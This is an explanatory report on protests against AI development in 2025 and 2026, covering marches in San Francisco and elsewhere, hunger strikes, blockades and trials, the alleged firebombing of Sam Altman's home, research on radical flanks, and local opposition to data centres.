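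MIRI has tried to work out what adequate checks would involve. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's proposed treaty, Scher (2025) described an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research. Scher drew on past arms control agreements but acknowledged that verification would be difficult, particularly telling benign AI from dangerous AI. This is partly because a data centre can train a new model or run an old one for customers, often on the same chips, so an inspector who finds the machines busy has not necessarily found a violation.

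Before the second march, Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that it would help to build systems for checking that developers everywhere had stopped. If such systems existed, it expected Anthropic to pause when other leading developers verifiably did so. The statement is close to what the marchers wanted, but it depends on verification systems that nobody has built. The company also said only what it expected to do, and Trazzi objected that this was not a commitment.

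In late July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked Washington to support an international way of slowing AI development. Critics raised further objections. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected the responses, most of which also apply to the marchers' demand. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. Under a conditional pause, American laboratories would not stop unless Chinese ones did, but this means a single unwilling developer can prevent the pause.

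Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought the companies were acting in bad faith, since "they could just stop". This is unfair to an executive who sincerely believes that a more reckless rival would take over, but it is a reasonable reply to anyone who uses the condition as an excuse for doing nothing in the meantime. Other critics suspected established companies of trying to shut out competitors. A pause would benefit whoever was ahead when it began, though the protesters had asked for one before the petition existed.

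### A broader crowd in July

Stop the AI Race originally planned its second march for 27 June. On an early sign-up page, Stop the AI Race (2026) repeated the March demand and most of the reasons for it, but addressed Hassabis instead of Musk. The march took place on 11 July under the name "The AI Protest".

A few days beforehand, Trazzi (2026) wrote in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, a series of forum posts, that he expected about 200 people, including members of 13 groups, to march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They would ask the chief executives to stop developing more powerful models if every other major AI company "(and China)" did the same. The condition in March had already covered every major laboratory in the world, so naming China changed little, though it made explicit how much would have to happen first. No American chief executive can make China stop, so the promise is safer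 to give and less likely to take effect.

The organisers had recruited from a wider range of groups. In *You Should Come to The AI Protest*, an appeal to readers of the same forum, Mehta (2026) mentioned nurses, artists and climate advocates. Mehta warned that some marchers would care about data centres' water use, some about child sexual abuse material and child suicide, and that some would refuse to use AI at all. But the march itself was for a conditional pause. Mehta supported one on the grounds that human labour could lose all its value, that power could become concentrated while people gradually lost control, and that AI could cause a catastrophe or extinction.

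Job losses and concentrated power were therefore among the official reasons for the July march, but in a form that extinction-focused campaigners already accepted. Mehta was worried about the end of all paid work, which is a different concern from an illustrator's lost commission. None of the newcomers' particular complaints became a demand. A nurse or an opponent of data centres who joined was asking the same executives for the same promise as the programmers had in March.

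Before the march, the blogger Scott Alexander predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* that about half the participants would be "from our conspiracy", meaning people worried about existential risk, and half from "random anti-data-center-type groups". Alexander thought this was how such a protest had to work. Trazzi quoted the estimate approvingly, but it is not a count of who came.

Mehta also wanted AI company employees to join because, unlike the nurses and artists, they could say that they were building the technology and still wanted it to slow down. Mehta discussed their likely worries about being photographed, damaging their careers or looking like hypocrites. Among other things, Mehta advised them to come only if colleagues did too, so that no one person would get all the attention. This is the logic of the conditional pause on a smaller scale, and it is easier to carry out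 because colleagues can see whether the others have turned up.

The march went from OpenAI's office in Mission Bay towards Anthropic's headquarters, passing a baseball stadium with a game in progress. It had a marching band and, at the front, a blue banner saying that AI was not inevitable. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the writer Sloan (2026) put the crowd in the low hundreds, about as many as Trazzi had predicted, and found it "goofy and polite". On that estimate, the crowd could have been somewhat bigger than the one in March or about the same size.

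Sloan came because of the demand, and admired the movement for having an objective that somebody could conceivably meet. A march organised around the idea "AI BAD" would not have attracted Sloan. Sloan was less worried than many others there that AI would kill everyone, but thought it was reason enough to march that a powerful technology was changing the economy and people's minds faster than anyone could make sense of it.

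Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group represented at the March protest, had drawn the opposite conclusion. McCoy told Transformer that talk of extinction among rich technology workers was "not the message" to bring out hundreds of people, and that the protests that mattered would be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Transformer's writer agreed that a hedged request to chief executives "can only rally so many people". The commentator Anton Leicht feared that a popular movement would try to address everyone's concerns and lose sight of extinction, and doubted that demands that attract a crowd, such as a moratorium on data centres, would make good policy.

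The July march was a compromise between these positions. Its organisers invited people with other grievances but kept the original demand. Sloan's case is evidence that a narrow demand can attract someone from outside the usual circles, but it is only one case, and Sloan is a writer who had been thinking about AI for ten years. It is harder to say how many people stayed at home because the march did not address their own concerns.

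### From City Hall to a treaty

By September, Amodei and Altman both publicly favoured government action to slow the race, and some of their employees were warning that no company had worked out how to keep superintelligence under control (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Stop the AI Race responded with what Trazzi called a "rapid-response protest march" on Thursday 17 September. The march fell on the last day of Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce (Barmann, *Tuesday Morning Topline*, 2026).

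In the call for the march, Trazzi explained that the campaign was now "asking local authorities to step in" because the two chief executives had asked for government intervention and the federal government had not answered. The campaign wanted the mayor and the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier development within San Francisco. The planned route ran from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall. Trazzi invited company employees to join the appeal.

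This demand dropped the condition that had made the earlier one attractive. A pause enforced only in San Francisco would stop OpenAI and Anthropic while Google DeepMind in London and the Chinese companies carried on, which the executives said they could not accept. It would also be difficult to enforce, because a city can send inspectors to an office, but companies can train their models in data centres far outside the city. The appeal makes more sense as a way to embarrass the federal government into acting.

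About two dozen protesters came, Torrez (2026) reported for the television station KTVU in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. Trazzi had posted the call two days earlier, and the march was on a working morning, unlike the two Saturday marches. Torrez said the protesters were expressing "their disapproval of artificial intelligence", a broader message than any of the campaign's demands and close to the one Sloan would not have marched behind.

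In October the campaign became a partner in Irreplaceable's national walkout. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered the walkout's rally outside OpenAI. The campaign held its own next marches on Saturday 14 November in San Francisco, New York, Washington and Paris. Donald Trump was due to travel to China on 18 November for a summit of Pacific Rim countries and a meeting with Xi Jinping. *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, an entry in the French activist calendar L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, called on the two presidents to reach an agreement to stop the AI arms race.

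The Paris organisers, who included PauseAI's French counterpart Pause IA, planned a march from the American embassy to the Chinese one in support of an international treaty, according to Boero's *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (2026). It was to end at the Trocadéro, where the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Protesters also gathered outside OpenAI, and a Greek news report, Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026), quoted the warning that nobody wins a race to the cliff.

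| March | Whom the campaign asked | What it asked for | Who called or joined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | A public promise to pause frontier development if every other major laboratory does | Stop the AI Race, with people from PauseAI, QuitGPT and Humans First |
| 11 July | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | The same promise, with China named in the condition | Stop the AI Race and a coalition of 13 groups |
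| 17 September | The mayor and Board of Supervisors of San Francisco | An "AI Emergency" and an enforced pause in the city | Stop the AI Race |
| 14 November | Presidents Trump and Xi | An agreement to stop the AI arms race | Stop the AI Race, with Pause IA in Paris |

Stop the AI Race made all these changes itself. The groups that joined in July brought complaints about data centres, creative work and children's safety, but the campaign added no demands on these issues. It did invite a wider range of people and address people with more power.

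A treaty would address the main weakness of the March demand, because governments can order inspections and punish companies that cheat, while rival companies can't. But the November demand was much vaguer. Anyone could have checked whether Altman had made the promise the marchers wanted in March. Trump and Xi could announce an agreement on the AI arms race that covered only weapons, or that set up further talks, and the campaign would have to argue about whether it counted.

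Turnout did not rise steadily as the campaign widened its appeal. The March march drew 150 to 200 people, the July one a crowd in the low hundreds, and the September one about two dozen. November is hard to compare with the earlier marches because the campaign marched in four cities on the same day. The July march had more partner groups than the one in March, but it also benefited from following an earlier march and from several more months of alarming AI news. The September march had a new demand, two days' notice and a 9 a.m. weekday start, any of which could have kept people away.

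## Hunger strikes, blockades and the attack on Sam Altman's home

A few campaigners have taken more time and risk than marching requires, fasting for weeks outside AI companies or chaining an office shut and going to jail for it. Those actions were nonviolent. In April 2026 a man allegedly firebombed Sam Altman's home, and critics asked whether the campaigners' warnings had encouraged him.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

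On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and began a hunger strike. He was a 45-year-old father of two and an experienced protester. In 2022 he had fasted for two weeks over climate change outside a county mayor's offices in Miami. He had also spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court overturned the right to abortion, according to Morgan's (2026) profile of him in UnHerd.

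A few days later Michaël Trazzi, who later organised the San Francisco marches of 2026, began fasting outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet also fasted. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi had stopped by mid-September after fainting, while Sheremet continued. Reichstadter took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. In Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026), he said he stopped when his "body was beginning to shut down".

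Reichstadter called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop at once and repair the harm they had done. He also wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk and call for an end to the technology's development. Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis publicly commit DeepMind to a conditional pause. Marchers in London and San Francisco made the same demand the following year. Hassabis had endorsed the idea by then, but there is no evidence that the fast influenced him.

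Reichstadter's main fear was extinction, but he began with present harms. Wilkins, in *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*, quoted his statement that AI was "being used to inflict serious harm on our society today" and threatened greater damage tomorrow. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a supporter who sat with him, told The San Francisco Standard that she worried about lost jobs, data privacy and the energy that data centres use. She had met Reichstadter about three months earlier, at a protest against the Trump administration's immigration policies.

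Neither company responded, according to Morgan. Dazed reported that several researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby offices stopped to talk to the London strikers, but many more walked past looking at the floor.

By day 16 Reichstadter was comparing the protest with the 1963 civil rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, where police jailed thousands of schoolchildren, changing many Americans' views of segregation. But Birmingham's authorities had to respond to the children while the country watched, whereas Anthropic could leave one man sitting on the pavement. The strikes brought coverage in Business Insider, The Verge and other outlets, but a fast puts pressure on a company only if its leaders are ashamed of it or expect the public to blame them.

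### Blocking OpenAI's doors

Stop AI specialised in blockades. KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) reported that three members had chained themselves to the doors of OpenAI's offices in 2024. The blockade that led to a trial took place on 22 February 2025, when protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they were on private property and could keep protesting a few feet away on the public pavement. They refused to move, so the officers cited them and cut the chain, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*.

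One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught engineering at City College of San Francisco for 40 years. She became the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in the city, and she planned to plead necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. To support this plea, her legal team wanted evidence from Altman, who had once described the worst outcome of AI as "lights out for all of us". In November 2025 an investigator served him with a subpoena on stage during a public appearance. Stop AI said a jury of ordinary people would consider the extinction threat for the first time in history. A court quashed the subpoena in December.

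Necessity is a difficult defence for this kind of protest. California courts generally require the defendant to show that the harm was imminent and that there was no adequate legal way to prevent it. Imminence is hard to show because experts disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, let alone when. The lack of a legal alternative is probably even harder to show, since the police had offered the protesters a lawful place to stand, and PauseAI was marching and lobbying legally for much the same cause.

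In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The prosecutor praised the jurors because they "stayed focused on the facts of the case and the governing law". Stop AI had hoped they would look beyond these. Kaufmyn could have received up to a year in jail. She had guessed 30 days but was sentenced to 14 days minus time served, or about a week, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). She reported to jail in August.

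News outlets called Kaufmyn the first person jailed for protesting against AI, but "the first to serve a sentence for it" would be more accurate. Goldman reported that officers had booked Reichstadter into the county jail the previous December for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI. In February 2026 Reichstadter was still awaiting trial over the 2025 blockade.

Kaufmyn had said before the trial that she would accept the consequences because her focus was on "getting the message out". The trial itself did little to achieve this. About 20 members of Stop AI held a press conference on the steps of City Hall that morning, but Gazetteer SF was the only outlet to come. Her jail sentence brought the message much more attention. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) carried her appeal to the heads of the AI companies, and the American news programme Democracy Now! broadcast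 a call from the jail in *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*.

In that call Kaufmyn said that AI systems would eventually take control and might kill everyone. She then talked for longer about Israel's use of AI to find targets in Gaza, and about surveillance, job losses and suicides. She had earlier told Morgan that the underlying problem was "corporations running the world", and that Stop AI wanted to be honest about the stakes without making its message "all doom". By then her view of who was to blame was close to Pull the Plug's.

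Other groups were also adopting the tactic. On 10 August 2026, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office, in a sit-in organised by Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the sit-in lasted two hours and that police arrested 13 people for unlawful entry. The students' signs accused OpenAI of buying senators. In the statement Wilkins quoted, Raya Gupta, an organiser, spoke about jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections, and did not mention extinction. Some people are therefore willing to risk arrest over AI for reasons other than fear that it will kill them.

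### The security alert of November 2025

By the autumn of 2025, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, had become the leader of Stop AI and was moving the group away from its exclusive focus on extinction. Hall thought that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the group who was then 27, apparently saw this as a retreat. According to Morgan, Kirchner stormed out of a planning meeting in November, came back to ask for access to the group's money, and hit Hall in the head several times when he was refused. Hall said Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

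On 21 November OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". Techdirt described a warning that he might be armed. He had been due to speak outside the courthouse that morning with Kaufmyn and Reichstadter about their upcoming trial. He missed his court date, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest.

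It is still unclear how direct the threat was. Morgan writes that a member of Stop AI called the police as a precaution, and that members say they knew of no specific threat. No attack followed. Kirchner's bicycle and camping gear were missing from his house, and nobody in the group had seen him again by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026. At the press conference, she used the livestream to ask him to get in touch.

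Stop AI expelled Kirchner, described what had happened in a public post and restated its commitment to nonviolence. It held a vigil at City Hall, where members prayed for everyone's safety, including that of people who work at AI companies. Extinction Rebellion members began mentoring the group on how activists can look after each other. PauseAI condemned Kirchner's actions and said it had no connection with him. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, told fellow campaigners to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027.

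Friends said Kirchner had become consumed by the thought that AI might harm his sister. His case gives some support to the worry that constant talk of extinction can harm people. But the quarrel at the meeting was about softening that message, which suggests a group can also lose its most frightened members by broadening its appeal.

### The attack in April 2026

Between 3 and 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It started a small fire at the top of the driveway gate and injured nobody, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters three miles away. Prosecutors allege that he had hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill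 anyone inside.

Federal prosecutors said in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that officers found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning". They allege that Moreno-Gama wrote the document, in which he called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. They also allege that he admitted trying to kill Altman. He also warned in his writings of humanity's "impending extinction", according to court filings described in Newsday (2026).

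Moreno-Gama faces federal and state prosecutions. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The legal definition of a firearm includes firebombs. In the state case he faces eight charges, including two counts of attempted murder, Courthouse News reported, and could receive between 19 years and life. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May.

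His lawyer, Diamond Ward, calls the case "a property crime at best" and says that Moreno-Gama was in acute psychosis and had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger from AI. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, replied that the evidence shows an intent to murder. On 8 July the court heard that Moreno-Gama's diagnosis made him eligible for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of a trial, but Ward said the defence was not pursuing it for now. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) gave 19 August as the date of the preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. As of the July hearing, no court had ruled on his guilt.

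Police also considered whether Moreno-Gama had help. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. Police arrested two other people after someone fired a gun near Altman's house that weekend. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, and Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear whether Altman was the target.

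### What the groups knew, and how people reacted

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. PauseAI said that none of the messages contained "explicit calls to violence". In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A volunteer recruiting for a march could have written the same thing, though it looks ominous after the attack.

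He also joined Stop AI's online forum several months before the attack. According to the group, he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. Both groups say he was never a member.

PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that the Discord server was separate from her organisation's channels and that Moreno-Gama had gone no further towards becoming a volunteer. She had been on her way to Washington for a lawful demonstration when reporters started asking her about him, and she felt "really smeared" by the association.

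Many people with no link to either group were less disapproving. Transformer quoted a Reddit user who joked about the attacker's skill at pouring a cocktail, and Instagram users, many posting under their full names, asking where to contribute to a bail fund. It compared them to the admirers of Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering a health insurance executive in 2024. These few comments don't show how common such feelings are, and the joke was not necessarily an endorsement. But Transformer found that the applause came mostly from outsiders who dislike billionaires, while people who share Moreno-Gama's fear of extinction quickly condemned him.

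### Do the warnings lead to violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, thinks they share responsibility for the attack. She acknowledged to Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence. But she argues that young, anxious followers in search of a purpose can become radicalised when prominent people keep telling them that extinction is imminent, whether or not anyone calls for violence. She considers the November alert a warning that the movement ignored.

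Extinction-focused campaigners face the difficulty that someone who believes a few executives are about to kill everyone may conclude that hurting one of them is the lesser evil. Not everyone in the movement has been careful with their words. John Sherman, a podcaster who warns about AI risk, lost a job at the Center for AI Safety about two weeks after it hired him, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the companies down.

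But the argument that the risk of extinction justifies murder also fails on its own terms. In the race PauseAI describes, killing one executive would not stop the others. It would probably make the treaty PauseAI wants harder to get, because politicians would be more reluctant to be seen with the treaty's supporters.

Transformer instead blamed the absence of a movement around the warnings more than the warnings themselves. It argued that AI safety researchers raised the alarm before they had built a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. Its main evidence was the climate movement, whose activists have told the public for decades that the stakes are existential. Oil executives have not faced as much violence as one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI drew a similar conclusion, telling Goldman that nonviolent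 organising had become more important because it would "give people something other than violence to do".

The two known cases fit this explanation only loosely. Kirchner had helped found a group that offered hunger strikes, blockades and a trial as outlets, yet he was still reportedly ready to give up on nonviolence. Moreno-Gama had spent two years on the server of a group that organises lawful protests without becoming part of the movement. A larger movement might have drawn him in, or it might have had more members like him whom nobody knew well. Stop AI's ban on talk of violence was clearly right, but it also meant that a man who had asked about violence went quiet, and nobody there could tell what he was thinking.

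Two cases are too few to settle whether the warnings are dangerous. Thousands of people have heard them and done no more than march, and both men were apparently unwell. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the existence of such groups, and that people too easily confuse those who want regulation or a pause with those who want to destroy technology by force. Lubrano advised engaging with the groups' concerns, since ignoring them can feed resentment.

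### Radical flanks

Moderate campaigners have to worry about how extreme acts affect the rest of their movement. Researchers call the part of a movement with more extreme tactics or demands than the rest its radical flank. It could discredit the moderates by association or make them look reasonable by comparison.

In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments on this question, with 2,772 American participants in total. One concerned the animal rights movement and the other the climate movement. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers kept the moderate group the same but varied whether the second group's agenda was moderate or radical, and whether its tactics were moderate or included actions such as property destruction or violence.

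Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics. The contrast made the moderates seem less radical, so participants identified with them more. A radical agenda did not have this effect. However, the radicals themselves usually lose support. In experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that tactics such as blocking roads and vandalism reduced support for the movements that used them.

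A 2024 British study looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a group opposed to new oil and gas projects, spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues, including Simpson, had the pollster YouGov survey 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from about 50 to about 53 percent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth and support it more.

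The rise was small, and the study had no control group. A United Nations climate summit was taking place at the time, which by itself could have raised support for environmental groups. The link with awareness of Just Stop Oil makes the radical flank a more plausible cause, but people who noticed the protests may also have been following other climate news.

If the effect carries over to AI, Stop AI's blockades might help PauseAI. The experiments suggest that any benefit would come from the blockades, not from Stop AI's more radical demand for a permanent ban. But people have to notice the radicals, and a motorway protest that delays thousands of drivers is much more noticeable than a padlock on an office door on a Saturday. People also have to tell the two groups apart. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades, whereas Goldman had to explain to Fortune's readers that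 PauseAI and Stop AI were different organisations.

These findings give no reason to expect the attack on Altman's home to help anyone. Just Stop Oil's protests were nonviolent, so the British study doesn't directly apply to firebombs. The experiments included violence among the radical tactics, but participants read about two clearly separate groups and gave their opinions straight afterwards. They did not see a week of news reports linking the suspect in an attempted murder to the moderate group. PauseAI spent the days after the attack explaining its relationship to Moreno-Gama, which is closer to guilt by association than to looking better by comparison.

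Evidence on real violence is more discouraging. In a 2015 paper, Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, some of which took place alongside an armed struggle. They found that the armed struggles did not make the nonviolent campaigns more likely to succeed. Campaigns alongside an armed struggle tended to attract fewer participants, which lowered their chances. The comparison with AI protest is rough, because those campaigns were trying to bring down governments or end occupations, and a lone attacker is not an armed movement. But a campaign whose marches draw a few hundred people would be badly weakened if violence frightened many of them away.

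## Local opposition to data centres

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers. Local campaigns to block these buildings have succeeded far more often than marches on company offices, and have involved many people who would not attend a march about superintelligence.

A resident can oppose a data centre near her home because she expects fan noise and higher electricity bills, without having any view about where AI is heading. The decision also often belongs to a local council or planning commission, which can refuse permission and may need her vote, while protesters outside OpenAI are seeking a promise from executives who can ignore them. *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, cites a count by the energy news site Heatmap of more than 25 American projects that developers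 cancelled in 2025 after local opposition. About 40 percent of the projects that met such opposition were cancelled. No campaign for a pause in AI development has a comparable record, although some of the cancelled projects might have failed anyway for lack of power or customers.

### From a hearing to a withdrawal

In 2025 a developer wanted a zoning exemption from Howell Township, a community of around 8,000 people in southern Michigan, for a billion-dollar data centre reportedly meant for Meta. The township's planning commission took up the proposal on 23 September. Its meetings normally draw about three people, according to its vice chair, Robert Spaulding, but hundreds came to this one, and the commission had to move it to a larger space.

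More than a hundred people spoke against the plan, and the meeting went on past two in the morning. Almost two-thirds of them mentioned water. One said the complex would destroy "our rural nature that we all love so much". Dan Bonello, who helped organise the opposition, told a local newspaper that it was "not political" and included goths with rings in their noses and "grandmas with walkers". The crowd was much more mixed than the one that marched in San Francisco the following March.

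In November the township imposed a six-month moratorium on data centre development. The developer later withdrew, so the township never had to refuse the project outright. A delay probably hurts a developer more than it hurts residents, because the developer is competing with others for customers and electricity and can look for another site.

Residents of Monterey Park, in Los Angeles County, argued that a proposed data centre would cause noise and air pollution and raise electricity rates, according to Governing, a magazine about state and local government. The developer, HMC StratCap, withdrew in March 2026, but the city still voted on a permanent ban. Amy Wong, a co-founder of the group San Gabriel Valley Progressive Action, explained that future councils could not overturn a ban passed by voters, even if developers paid to elect friendly candidates. The measure won more than 86 percent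 of the vote in the unofficial count, and Inside Towers' *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban* described it as probably the first permanent ban that American voters had approved. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, complained that the result "sends a signal that the area is closed for business".

Applied Digital's plan for a 280-megawatt data centre in Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 819 people, became public in August 2025, and the city council approved it the next month. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reported that Michael Swartz and other residents who felt "blindsided" then formed a group called Voices of Harwood. They were too late to stop the project, so they wrote a ballot measure about future ones.

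### The ballot measures of 3 November 2026

Harwood's measure was one of 41 local measures about data centres on ballots in 10 states on 3 November, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side that wanted to limit or discourage data centres won every contest except Harwood's. Mahoney (2026) reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that this side received 77 percent of all the votes and that citizens, not elected officials, had initiated more than half of the measures.

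Local measures on data centres varied considerably. Ohio had 21 of them, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Some Ohio towns banned data centres outright, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Three places in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums. A community in Wisconsin will now vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Several of the Illinois measures were advisory, so officials can ignore the results.

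Harwood's measure was among the milder ones. It would have required an independent technical review of large projects, at least one public hearing, and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). It would not have affected Applied Digital's site. Voters rejected it 325 to 105. The mayor, Blake Hankey, had argued that the process would be too expensive for a small city and could deter other businesses. The regional chamber of commerce helped pay for mailers against it, and Swartz said that someone had rewritten the summary on the ballot to make the proposal sound more burdensome.

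This was a win for the industry, but Hankey objected to treating it as a referendum on data centres. Many Harwood voters may have disliked the paperwork, or seen little point in new rules once the town's one big project had permission.

The other 40 results are also weaker evidence of national opinion than they look. Measures usually reach the ballot because some residents are already angry, so these towns were not a random sample. The margins do show that the opponents who crowd into public hearings can have the support of most of their neighbours.

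### Opposition across parties

National polls also find majorities against local data centres. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reported that in March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed having a data centre nearby, compared with 53 percent who opposed having a nuclear power plant nearby.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) put opposition at just 49 percent at about the same time. The two pollsters' results probably differed so much because Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and many did. By July, opposition in the Annenberg survey had risen to 61 percent.

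Democrats are more hostile to data centres than Republicans in all the polls, but the gap is modest for American politics. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* describes a poll for Politico that asked people about a data centre within three miles of their homes and compared their answers by 2024 vote.

| Poll (2026) | Whom it counted | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
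| Gallup, March | People strongly opposed | 56% | 39% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June to July | People somewhat or strongly opposed | 69% | 54% |
| Politico, July | People opposed, by 2024 presidential vote | 53% (Harris) | 33% (Trump) |

The Politico poll suggests that the issue is becoming more partisan, since hostility had grown faster among Democrats.

In the Annenberg survey, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in about four months, while the share of people who expected AI to be bad for the country stayed at around 40 percent. People who used AI almost every day were much more optimistic about it than people who never did, but they were almost as likely to oppose a data centre nearby (60 percent against 64 percent). When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the resources that data centres use, and far fewer mentioned AI itself. Campaigners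 for a pause therefore can't assume that everyone who opposes a data centre at a zoning hearing is a potential recruit.

The share of Americans who said data centres were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby also rose, from 30 percent in January to 49 percent in a later Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*).

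### The British days of action

On 27 and 28 February 2026, the environmental charity Global Action Plan coordinated protests around Britain under the slogan "Stop Dirty Data Centres". Oliver Hayes, the charity's head of campaigns, said that unchecked construction was putting the country's climate targets at risk (Reuters, *UK activists plan protests over climate, social impacts of AI data centres*, 2026). The first protest was outside the energy department in London. That day the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, admitted that the effect of data centres on the effort to reach net zero was "inherently uncertain".

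Global Action Plan's *Campaigners unite to stop dirty Data Centres* (2026) described the more specific concerns of local groups. In east London, Save Brick Lane wanted social housing on a former brewery site where a developer had proposed a data centre. In Potters Bar, campaigners defending 85 acres of green belt talked to people arriving at a consultation held by the data centre operator Equinix. In North Ockendon, on London's eastern edge, residents faced a proposed 600-megawatt site and feared they would have only 30 days to read more than 2,700 pages of documents. The residents' association in Iver Heath, Buckinghamshire, called for a moratorium on all future hyperscale data centres (very large ones that serve the biggest technology companies) until there had been a public inquiry.

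These residents were in a weaker position than those in Howell, because the British government wanted to speed up planning approval for data centres. Iver Heath's association complained that ministers treated the centres as "vital infrastructure" and allowed too little scrutiny.

The London march past the AI companies' offices was part of the same two days of protest. Pull the Plug was among the groups supporting the data centre protests, but PauseAI, which helped to organise the march, does not appear on Global Action Plan's list of supporters. The protesters in Potters Bar and those who feared human extinction were mostly in different places and may not have known much about each other.

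### Electricity bills and water

Good evidence supports the complaint that data centres raise electricity bills, though the amount varies from place to place. A utility may have to build power stations and lines to supply a data centre, and regulators often spread part of the cost across all its customers. Data centres can also raise the price of electricity by increasing demand faster than supply grows. But a large new customer can lower other people's bills by sharing the cost of the existing network.

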